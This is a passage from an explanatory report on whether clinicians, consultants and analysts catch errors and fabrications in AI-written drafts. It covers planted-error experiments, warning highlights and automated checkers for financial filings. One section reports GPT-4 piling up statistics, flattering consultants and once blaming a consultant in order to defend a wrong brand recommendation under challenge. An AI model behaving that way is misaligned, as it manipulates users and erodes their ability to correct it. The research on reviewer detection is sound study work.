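The San Francisco comparison has the opposite problem, because it set unedited AI drafts against finished physician summaries, although hospitals expect a doctor to correct the draft first. What matters for patients is how an AI note compares, after review, with a physician's own finished note. The NYU Langone comparison came closest to testing this because residents edited both versions, and the AI versions still had slightly more invented or erroneous content. But it also gave the physicians' summaries an extra round of editing they would not normally get.

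### What happens at the signature

Fox and colleagues, like Asgari and colleagues, counted errors in unsigned drafts. Such audits estimate p, the share of faulty drafts, but not d, the detection rate. Fox and colleagues suspect that a precise but invented date will get past a busy clinician because it looks like careful work, but they say they did not test this.

The Stanford feedback covers only what the physicians noticed, so its 2% is closer to the share of drafts affected multiplied by the fraction of those that the physicians noticed. The true share would be 6% if they noticed a third of the affected drafts, and 20% if they noticed a tenth. Dividing the Stanford rate by another audit's rate would not give the fraction they noticed, because the software, documents and definitions all differ.

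The amount of editing does not measure d either. NYU Langone's percentage counts changed characters, so a resident who rewrote a clumsy paragraph but left a false drug in it would have scored as a heavy editor. Another resident might have removed an invented detail without noticing it, simply by cutting a paragraph for length.

A 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, comes closer because it applied two kinds of review to the same AI notes. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. The software may have flagged statements that were not errors, so these figures do not show that the clinicians caught only a quarter of the faulty notes. In a related study by some of the same researchers, ten clinicians reached only fair agreement on whether flagged errors were real. Bergman and colleagues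 all work for the company whose scribe they evaluated, and the clinicians were reviewing notes for research, not signing them between appointments.

Fox and colleagues say the obvious next step is to test which of the errors they verified clinicians catch before signing. Other researchers have planted errors themselves.

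## Experiments with clinicians

Experiments with planted errors can measure how often clinicians catch errors, which audits of unsigned drafts do not show. Clinicians in these experiments did not find errors reliably. Primary care physicians checking AI-written replies to patients caught about a third of the faulty drafts, while one senior radiologist, whose only task was to find mistakes in reports, caught 94% of the errors. Few of the planted errors were fabrications, and none of the participants signed an AI-written note of a consultation they had just held.

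### Errors in replies to patients

Many American patients can write to their doctor through a website, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians answer. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington were given 18 simulated messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. They could edit each draft before submitting it. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

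Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

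In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. Between 35 and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% left each error in place, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but still sent the error, so an edited draft has not necessarily been checked.

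In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 correct drafts led the physicians to check less. That fits the research on complacency, but no group answered the messages without AI, so we can't tell how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

None of the four errors is strictly a fabrication. The vaccination advice had presumably once been correct, and the two missed emergencies are closer to omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* notes that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. This is a little surprising, because a reviewer can see a wrong word but has to think of a missing warning. The similar rates give no reason to expect that the physicians would have caught an invented test result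 much more often.

The sample was also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Four other errors might also have produced a very different average. And the result applies only to drafts that clinicians use, because an error in an unused draft reaches nobody. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts their system offered.

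### Reviewers who know there are errors to find

Clinicians caught a larger share of errors when finding them was the whole task. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 64 errors in 50 reports from a hospital in Guangzhou and mixed these reports with 50 correct ones. Twelve radiologists proofread all 100. The four residents caught between 36 and 53% of the errors, the four attending radiologists between 66 and 70%, and the four senior radiologists between 72 and 94%. The average was about 65%, roughly double the rate in the message experiment. The radiologists wrongly flagged between 2 and 8% of the reports.

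People had written these reports, and many of the planted errors contradicted something else in the same report. One section might describe a fracture in the left hand and another a fracture in the right. A careful reader can catch that without opening another document, but an invented allergy in an AI note usually contradicts nothing else in the note. The task also took between 109 and 193 seconds per report, with no patient waiting.

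The planted errors closest to fabrications were insertions, which were wrong words or phrases that did not belong in the report. The radiologists caught a little over 60% of them and about the same share of the omissions. The residents caught insertions in only 13 of 32 chances, compared with 28 of 32 for the senior radiologists. These differences are rough because each reader saw only eight insertions, but a hospital that has its most junior doctors check drafts should not assume they will catch errors at the average rate.

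The study also bears on whether a second reviewer helps. Two of the attending radiologists agreed on which errors they found barely more than chance would predict, so their misses were close to independent, as the formula for two reviewers assumes. One caught 69% of the errors and the other 66%, so together they would have caught about 89%. Other pairs agreed much more closely and would have gained less from working together. Shen and colleagues interpret the low agreement less favorably, as a sign that judging errors is subjective.

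An even higher detection rate comes from *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare. It cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This shows that people can correct a draft when its errors are easy to recognize. Speech recognition only turns sound into words, and its mistakes are often words that make no sense in context, whereas a language model's inventions usually read well.

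*MEDEC* (2024), a test of finding and correcting medical errors in clinical notes, found that doctors outperformed the language models of the time. In the radiology study, however, a model that had seen six example reports caught 84% of the errors. One radiologist caught more, another caught the same share, and the rest caught fewer.

### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

Several teams have tested what doctors do when an AI system gives them a wrong diagnosis. These experiments show how far doctors defer to fluent but mistaken text, although judging a diagnosis is a different task from checking a summary.

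Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for a randomised trial, which NEJM AI published in 2026. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

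*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that participants given flawed advice scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, while those given error-free advice scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% with error-free advice.

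The physicians did not simply copy the errors. If the flawed-advice group matched the other group's 90.5% accuracy on its three cases with correct advice, it must have been right in about 62% of its three flawed cases to reach 76.1% overall. But 62% isn't a detection rate, because some physicians may have avoided an error by never reading it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Those who did were probably misled more often than the group as a whole.

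The trial compared flawed AI advice with good AI advice and had no group working without AI. It therefore shows that errors in the advice made doctors do worse than they would have with correct advice, but not that they would have done better alone. That depends on how much good advice helps. In another trial, which Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores (76% with it, 74% without), even though the model alone scored 92%. If good advice helps that little, most of the 14-point loss would remain in a comparison with unaided doctors, but if it helps a lot, the flawed-advice group may have done about as well as unaided doctors would have. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors without removing it.

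The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described earlier, also compared the effects of wrong and right suggestions. As in the Guangzhou study, experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

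*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compares physicians' diagnoses with and without suggestions from an AI assistant. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient and chose up to three diagnoses after each. The assistant listened to every consultation, but its suggestions appeared on the physician's screen in only some of them, chosen at random.

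When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Physicians often made the same mistake as the assistant on their own, so counting only how often they agreed with wrong advice would overstate the advice's effect. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (P = .09), so this study doesn't settle how much seeing the suggestion misled them.

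The system made these errors itself, which is an advantage over planted errors. Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their choices in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, and the physicians without AI could not look anything up. One author works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

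### Warning signals and highlighted sentences

If doctors follow wrong advice because it looks as good as right advice, a hospital could try to make the two look different. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician again received six cases, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also received a behavioral nudge.

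The nudge had two parts. Before the cases, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to anchor their expectations of it. Then each recommendation came with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Syfrah, which lists clinical trials, gives the example of red for low confidence. The researchers based the rating on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Such models should share fewer mistakes than three copies of the same model, so a recommendation that all three rate poorly is worth rechecking.

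Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It is unclear how much of the loss from erroneous advice the nudge recovered, because the second trial had no group with error-free advice. The 14-point loss in the first trial is not a reliable substitute, since the second trial used different physicians and a newer model. The second trial also tested the anchor and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain.

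A signal of this kind may work better on planted errors than on a language model's own mistakes. The errors in the recommendations were deliberate, so there was no reason to expect the three rating models to share them. All three could miss a mistake that language models commonly make, and it would get a green light. Averaging the ratings can also hide a disagreement. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 90% and the third rates it at 30%, the average is a mediocre 70%, even though the third model has detected the error.

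In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system on summaries themselves. Their software marks in red the summary sentences that the source may not support, and in blue the important source sentences that the summary seems to leave out. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays, 37 of them with the marks. They had to highlight important content missing from each summary and then edit the summary. The errors arose when an AI model wrote the summaries and were not planted by the researchers. GPT-5 labelled what the summaries left out.

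The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the marks and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .08). The paper's headline figure is 79.0% because it also counts omissions that the software marked on screen but the clinician did not highlight. A review took about 11 minutes with or without the marks.

Disagreement about what matters may explain part of the remaining shortfall. Two clinicians who labelled omissions for the same project did not always agree with each other or with GPT-5, so some "missed" omissions may be details that a clinician noticed but thought unimportant.

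The result for invented content is more discouraging, because the clinicians edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the software had marked them. They also repaired omissions to a similar extent with and without the marks, according to an automated check of the edited summaries. Bedi and colleagues did not record whether each mark was accepted or rejected, so it is unclear whether the clinicians overlooked the red sentences, disagreed with the software or would have corrected those sentences anyway. A system can mark most of the errors and still leave the final document about as faulty as before, although a study of only three clinicians can't rule out a useful effect.

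### Links from each claim to the record

Software can show clinicians where a sentence came from instead of judging it for them. Duke University's health system built Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to the passage or laboratory value it used. In theory, this makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues asked 20 doctors, nurses and other clinical staff to complete ten tasks each, such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Participants did five tasks with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the patients and told participants to verify Scout's output. Tasks took 6.0 minutes on average with Scout and 9.7 without, a 37.6% reduction.

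Senior physicians then scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing how participants had produced it. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61), so the faster work was at most slightly less accurate. Completeness was 0.84 points higher, but participants rated their own performance a little lower when they used Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people are more confident in facts they have found themselves. This lower confidence may be safer than the confidence of the physicians who sent out two thirds of the faulty replies.

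The trial doesn't show that links help people catch fabrications, because the researchers planted no errors. Equal accuracy could mean that participants caught Scout's mistakes or that there were few to catch. The team checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand, across five patients, and every claim had some related content in the patient's chart. However, some claims were based on an old entry that a newer one contradicted.

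Links should help clinicians catch invented data, because an invented allergy has no passage to link to, or links only to a passage about something else. They are less useful for catching an outdated claim, because a clinician who opens the link will find a passage that matches the summary and may stop there. Links also can't show what the summary leaves out. To learn how often clinicians open the links and what they then notice, researchers would have to repeat the trial with known errors in some of the answers.

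### How far the results apply to signed notes

Each experiment involved three to 72 clinicians. Such small numbers make the rates imprecise. They don't bias the rates, but other features of the designs probably do.

**Error rates.** In Biro's experiment, 22% of the drafts contained an error, and half of Qazi's cases and half of Shen's test reports were faulty. If errors are rarer in practice, research on rare targets suggests that clinicians will miss a larger share of them. The rate in practice depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues found a verified error in 31% of scribe notes, a higher rate than in Biro's experiment, but Stanford's physicians reported hallucinations in only two of 100 drafts. A doctor may therefore see small errors daily but a dangerous fabrication perhaps once every few months, and seeing the small errors will not necessarily keep the doctor alert to the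 dangerous ones.

Time pressure, fatigue and habit would lower detection in practice. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the clinicians in the *CARE* study took 11 minutes per summary, but few doctors can spend that long checking a note. The registry entry for Qazi's first trial, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts among the conditions that make uncritical acceptance more likely. These experiments also lasted hours at most, while a clinician may use the same scribe for years and get used to it being right.

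The patients in these experiments were invented or unfamiliar to the clinicians. A doctor signing a note of their own consultation can check it against memory, so they should catch more invented data, perhaps much more. Doctors in practice can also phone the patient or ask a nurse.

Some participants may have checked less carefully than they would for a real patient, because a mistake in an experiment harms nobody. But participants also knew that researchers would examine their work, which tends to make people more careful. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

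**Advice and summaries.** Rejecting a wrong diagnosis takes judgment, and even a careful doctor may fail. Checking whether a transcript mentions an aspirin allergy is simpler, so a clinician who opens the source should catch fabrications more often than Qazi's physicians caught wrong diagnoses. A clinician who doesn't open it may catch them less often, because an invented blood pressure that is normal gives no sign of being wrong. Qazi's physicians could work out their own answer from the case, and Biro's physicians could see the child's symptoms in the message.

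The detection rate measured with planted errors also depends on the mix of errors that researchers choose, and larger samples would not fix this. If reviewers catch 80% of obvious errors and 20% of plausible ones, a test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 50%. But if 90% of errors in real drafts are plausible, the same reviewers would catch only 26% of errors overall. Researchers tend to plant errors that experts will agree are wrong, which probably favours obvious ones. Newer models may make fewer obvious errors, which would widen the gap between detection rates in tests and in clinics.

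Researchers could avoid some of these problems by planting invented details in real drafts during normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms. But a false allergy in a real patient's draft is dangerous if the clinician misses it, and noticing it isn't enough, since the London summariser saw the errors and still saved the wrong version. The software would have to remove every planted error before the note entered the record, whatever the clinician did. A safer design would use simulated patients, as the Spanish study did. Each doctor would hold the consultation, receive an AI note containing one or two inventions, and have to sign it before the next patient came on the line.

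## Experiments with finance and business professionals

Researchers have run far fewer experiments of this kind in finance and business than in medicine. The most relevant one was at Accenture, a large consulting firm, where staff worked from AI drafts that contained known errors. Most of the others measured whether people trust AI text, remember it or act on it, so they don't show whether people would notice a false figure.

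### The Accenture and MIT experiment

Researchers from Accenture and MIT had 140 of Accenture's business research professionals write executive summaries of two company profiles, starting from ChatGPT drafts (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). The participants had 70 hours to submit both summaries, could consult any source and could use as much or as little of the drafts as they liked. They also received the prompts used to generate the drafts.

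In *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review), the researchers describe how they coloured the text. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the draft listed material from the prompt that the draft had left out. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt and terms in internal databases and public sources, as a sign that the text was probably correct. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all three colours, only orange and blue, or none.

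| Highlighting | Omissions found | Time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and probably correct text | 48% | 43% longer on the first summary, 61% on the second |

Participants without highlighting also missed more errors than those in the other groups, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. The researchers do not give the detection rates, which could be high or low. In the first summary, for example, people with highlighting might have missed 20% of the errors and people without it about 26%, in which case both groups caught most of the errors, or the figures might have been 70% and about 92%, in which case people without highlighting caught very few.

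The result for omissions is clearer and rather worrying. Participants passed over about half of the missing information even though the blue text showed them exactly what it was. Some may have done so on purpose, since every summary leaves things out, and the researchers do not explain how they distinguished deliberate cuts from oversights. Even so, the marks helped much more here than in the *CARE* study of clinicians. At Accenture, an omission was any text in the prompt that the draft lacked, while the clinicians had to judge what was important.

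The final summaries were 60 to 80% identical to the drafts. The researchers take this as a sign that participants anchored on ChatGPT's version, but a good draft needs few changes, so the similarity alone doesn't show careless review. They also suspect overconfidence, because all three groups answered similarly when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. In Beth Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Renée Gosline makes the same argument. The argument is weak because the question didn't ask participants how many errors they thought they had caught. The answers do suggest that participants learned little from the marks that they could use on a draft without them.

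### Why more highlighting need not help more

The group with all three colours spent much longer on the task and found slightly fewer omissions than the group with two (48% versus 54%). The difference could be due to chance, but the extra time produced no visible improvement. If a summary normally took 40 minutes with an AI draft, the third colour would have added 17 to 24 minutes.

One likely reason is that most of a decent draft is correct, so purple would cover much of the page and the few orange passages would stand out less. Purple could also mislead, because it marked matching terms, and a sentence can contain a real company, a real year and a real figure that belongs to a different year. A reviewer who takes purple as approval may skip this kind of misreading, which a comparison with the filing would catch.

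Readers may assume that the tool has cleared any text it leaves unmarked, which in a live product would include the errors the software had missed. The researchers left some planted errors unmarked, which could have tested this, but their published results do not separate marked errors from unmarked ones, so we can't tell whether highlighting made people more alert in general or only drew their eyes to the coloured passages.

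The highlighting may also have been better than a real tool's, because the researchers produced it with a mixture of algorithms and human work. They told participants it represented a hypothetical product. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would respond to highlighting that is often wrong. Accenture sells advice on adopting AI and had an interest in a result that makes human review look fixable, though the modest figures for omissions don't make the method look very effective.

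### Wrong advice on a business case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), another large consulting firm. The experiment tested judgment more than checking. Of the 758 consultants, 373 had to recommend which of a fictitious company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 picked the wrong brand when given the same material and instructions.

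Consultants who worked without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had GPT-4 and a short course in writing prompts. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance (P = .08), but there is no sign that the course protected anyone. Participants had an incentive to do well, because the top 20% had their names passed to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their bonus.

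Unlike the first of Qazi's trials with physicians, this experiment had a group without AI, so it shows that the consultants who used GPT-4 would have done better on this case without it. It doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody had planted an invented figure and some consultants may have reached the right answer without looking closely at GPT-4's recommendation. Today's models are much stronger and might well solve this case, so the size of the drop in performance is mainly of historical interest.

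A second result matters more for the colleague or supervisor who reviews a consultant's draft. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Without AI, wrong answers averaged 5.3 and correct answers 6.0. Wrong answers written with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong answers written without it, and so higher than the correct ones too. The graders weren't looking for errors, so these scores don't show whether a reviewer would catch them. But a supervisor who checks a draft more closely when its reasoning is muddled will get that warning less often when the consultant has used AI.

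### Questioning the model about its own answer

Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including Dell'Acqua, studied what happened when BCG consultants who doubted an AI answer asked the model to justify it. The research covered 4,339 prompts from consultants using GPT-4 to choose between a fictitious company's clothing brands, according to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and arguments for its original recommendation. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their input and promised transparency, but kept the recommendation. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly reassurance. In one reply, it blamed the consultant for the confusion because they had not provided any financial data.

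Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Thomas Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. In the 2023 experiment, 244 people had access to GPT-4 for the brand case, so the later study probably used the logs of that experiment. The 72 were probably the consultants who challenged the model.

Questioning the model brings in no independent evidence. The model composes its defence from the same material as before, plus its first answer, which is now part of the text it continues. It may correct itself, but a confident defence is not evidence that the answer was right. The defence also gives the consultant more to verify. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large amounts of unrequested data and analysis that could lead people to override their own expert judgment. A consultant who queries one growth rate and gets eight supporting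 figures now has nine numbers to look up, and any of the new ones could be invented.

It is less clear how much harm this did. Walsh does not report how many consultants dropped a justified objection, and there was no comparison with consultants who checked the answer elsewhere. The study describes GPT-4's replies in detail but does not measure detection. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer. He is right about the model's age, but his second objection is less convincing because 84.5% of the consultants who worked on the 2023 case without AI chose the same brand as its designers.

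A newer model might retract figures more readily when someone objects, but that wouldn't make the conversation a better check. If a model retracts true and false figures alike, its retraction is no more informative than its defence. Randazzo's team advises people to check facts outside the chat. For a company's operating margin, it helps to ask the model which page of the filing contains the figure, as long as the analyst then opens that page.

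### Studies of investors and auditors

There is some evidence that AI text can affect investment decisions, which would make uncaught errors more costly. Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp studied the AI summaries that The Wall Street Journal places above some of its articles. LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* reports that they compared 1,734 articles about 158 companies, and that about a third of the articles had an AI summary. They also ran an experiment in which business graduate students read articles with or without a summary.

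Ethier (2026) reports in *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI’s Biggest Assumptions* that articles with summaries drew more trading and stronger market reactions. The newspaper's choice of which articles to summarise could explain some of that difference. In the experiment, the summaries seemed to improve readers' comprehension and recall of the full article and to direct their attention to the points highlighted. That counts against the fear that summaries make people skim, but remembering a figure is different from noticing that it is false. The newspaper tells readers that an editor has reviewed each summary, according to *The WSJ Tests AI-Generated Summaries to Enhance Reader Experience*, so most were probably accurate. Readers would presumably remember a false figure better too if a summary highlighted it, but Cho and colleagues did not test this.

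Other researchers used Seeking Alpha, a website where contributors publish investment analysis, to study what happens when AI-generated articles become common and then suddenly disappear. In describing the work, the Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that some people assume AI-written content isn't worth their attention. Discounting every AI article equally would reduce the damage from a false figure, but it wouldn't help an investor identify which article contains the error.

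*Beyond Turing Test* (2024) describes an experiment with five finance professionals and eight students. They read summaries of companies' earnings calls, written by journalists or GPT-4, and decided whether to increase or decrease a holding over three days. They then read a professional or AI-written analysis that argued for a position, and decided again. The researchers hid the companies' names to keep the test fair, so participants could not look anything up in a filing. The experiment can therefore measure how much a text sways people, but not how well they check it.

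Many individual investors have no reviewer, so only they can catch a figure invented by a chatbot before they trade on it. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mostly to gather and interpret information.

Auditors check figures for a living, but experiments on them have mostly concerned trust. *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), from Gies Business at the University of Illinois, describes work by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla in which experienced auditors evaluated a patent's value with advice from an algorithm. They relied more on the algorithm if it could learn from new data than if it was fixed, especially when the value was hard to estimate. The study measured how much auditors relied on the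 advice, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments in which auditors complete a task on loan losses themselves or have AI do it. They predict that using AI will make auditors less motivated and their later judgments worse. They chose a task that AI can complete without human correction, which suits their question but means the experiments don't test whether auditors catch AI errors. They also cite earlier research in which auditors gave less weight to contradictory evidence from an AI system than to the same evidence from a human specialist. Auditors may therefore be more sceptical of AI than the physicians in Biro's experiment were, but this scepticism could also lead them to dismiss a correct warning.

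### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how many analysts or auditors catch false figures planted in earnings summaries or audit papers, though one may exist in the large accounting literature. The Accenture experiment comes closest, but it used company profiles and did not report detection rates for false statements.

Researchers could use material already built for testing software. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* took 100 questions and answers from company filings and earnings calls and made a false version of each answer by changing numbers by 10 to 50%, swapping names, reversing the direction of a change or adding invented facts. Chen and colleagues produced 4,086 usable examples covering nine types of error. An analyst who follows a company would probably spot revenue that is 50% too high, so a test for people also needs plenty of small errors.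 The false answers must not be recognizable by their style either. Chen and colleagues note that in PHANTOM, an earlier test set based on filings, false answers were on average more than twice as long as true ones.

The larger obstacle is the number of reviews required. To estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need reviewers to encounter a planted error about 100 times, and more if the same reviewers account for many of those encounters. If one summary in 20 contains an error, that takes 2,000 reviews, or 500 hours at 15 minutes each. If half of the summaries contain one, 200 reviews and 50 hours are enough, but the reviewers will soon learn to expect errors.

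The analysts should work to their usual deadlines, with the filing available but not already open at the right page. Researchers would need to log whether analysts opened it, record false alarms, and check whether those who noticed an error also removed it from the final version. A comparison group should review the same errors in drafts they believe a colleague wrote, because analysts may be poor at catching anyone's mistakes. A firm could run the experiment on reports it never intends to publish, so that missed errors would not harm clients.

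### Whether the results from clinicians carry over

Public filings are the best reason to expect higher detection in finance. An analyst who doubts a revenue figure can usually check it against the annual report in a minute or two, and software can do some of these checks. Anyone who looks up an invented figure should almost always catch it, except when the figure is calculated or its definition has changed.

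But having the source is not enough if people don't check the draft against it. The Accenture participants without highlighting had both the prompts and the drafts, and nearly three days to compare them, but found only 17% of what the drafts had left out. They might have caught a larger share of fabrications, because false figures are easier to find than omissions. Checking a summary with 40 figures also takes 40 minutes at a minute each, and an analyst may have several companies reporting on the same morning.

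The one-third detection rate from Biro's experiment can't be assumed to hold for all analysts. An analyst who compares every figure with the filing should do far better, while one who only checks that the draft makes sense has no obvious advantage over the physicians. The physicians' results are probably a better guide to consulting reports that have no filing to check against.

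## Tests of automated checkers

Software can compare every sentence of a summary with its source in seconds, which few clinicians or analysts have time to do. In the better tests so far, checkers caught about nine in ten of the errors they were built to find. They were worse at catching slightly wrong figures, faulty reasoning and omissions. A checker can also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the summary.

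### How a checker works

The simplest automated checker is a language model that receives the summary and the source and gives one verdict on the whole text. More developed systems check each claim separately. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes such a system for answers about company filings. It would check each claim in a sentence such as "Revenue rose 15% to $46.0 billion in 2025, driven by services" (the company and its figures are illustrative).

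The checker first splits the sentence into claims that can be right or wrong separately. The three claims here are that revenue in 2025 was $46.0 billion, that it rose 15% from 2024, and that services caused the rise.

FinGround then searches the filing for the passage or table cell that bears on each claim. For the first claim, that is the cell for total revenue in 2025. FinGround extracts the value, unit, period and company from the claim and compares each with the table, because "46.0" could also appear in the filing as one division's sales or the company's debt. It labels the claim "supported" if they match, "contradicted" if the filing gives something else, and "unverifiable" if it finds no relevant evidence.

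The filing may not state the growth rate, so the checker has to recompute it. It identifies the formula, fetches revenue for both years and does the arithmetic. If revenue in 2024 was $42.6 billion, the growth rate is

(46.0 − 42.6) / 42.6 ≈ 8.0%

and the filing contradicts the claim of 15%. FinGround uses a library of 47 such formulas and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

For the third claim, the checker looks for a sentence where the company explains the rise. If the filing shows only that services grew faster than other divisions, the claim is an inference, and the checker should flag it as unverifiable. The reviewer receives the flagged claims, ideally with the reason for each. Guo and colleagues tried the system with 24 analysts at one firm for four weeks. The analysts valued messages most when they showed the two conflicting figures side by side. A reference to the exact table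 cell let them verify a claim in seconds instead of minutes.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The checker may fetch the wrong row or lose a qualifier when it splits a sentence. Companies also restate old results. If this company later revised its 2024 revenue to $41.8 billion, growth would be about 10%, and a reader could find support for either rate. In FinGround's tests, restated figures caused 31% of the false alarms, and hedged language, such as "may" in a discussion of risks, caused 52%.

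FinGround can also rewrite the claims it flags. Guo and colleagues evaluated 300 rewritten claims and found that 4.1% contained a new error. In one case, the original answer gave the improvement in a company's operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. FinGround changed this to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1. The new error is harder for a reviewer to notice because it is much closer to the correct figure.

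### Checking a cited study

A cited study needs a separate check because the evidence is outside the source document. The checker first looks up the study's identifier, usually a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). If the reference has no identifier, or the identifier matches no record, the checker searches for the title in bibliographic databases. It then compares the reference's title, authors, journal and year with the record it found. Finally, it obtains the paper and tests whether it supports the summary's claim, using the same steps as for a company filing.

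Comparing titles would have caught the reference in Newfoundland's health plan that linked to a real article on another subject. Only the last step can catch a citation of a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and the large audit of references in medical journals didn't include that step.

Many genuine references contain mistakes, and a strict comparison of titles and authors would flag many of them. The checker therefore has to allow some differences, although allowing too many could match an invented title to a similar real one. Many databases also lack books, government reports and older articles, so the checker should report that it could not find a work and leave a person to decide whether it was invented.

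The last step is also the hardest to automate because many papers are behind paywalls. A checker that can read only the abstract can't confirm a figure from a table in the paper, so it should return "unverifiable" rather than "supported".

### Finding and inventing figures in annual reports

A checker can't verify a figure that it can't find or recalculate. Zhang and colleagues used a test called FAITH to measure how well models find or recalculate hidden numbers. They hid 2,406 values from the 2024 annual reports of 453 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The models had to recover each value from the surrounding sentences and the report's tables, which numbered about 19 on average.

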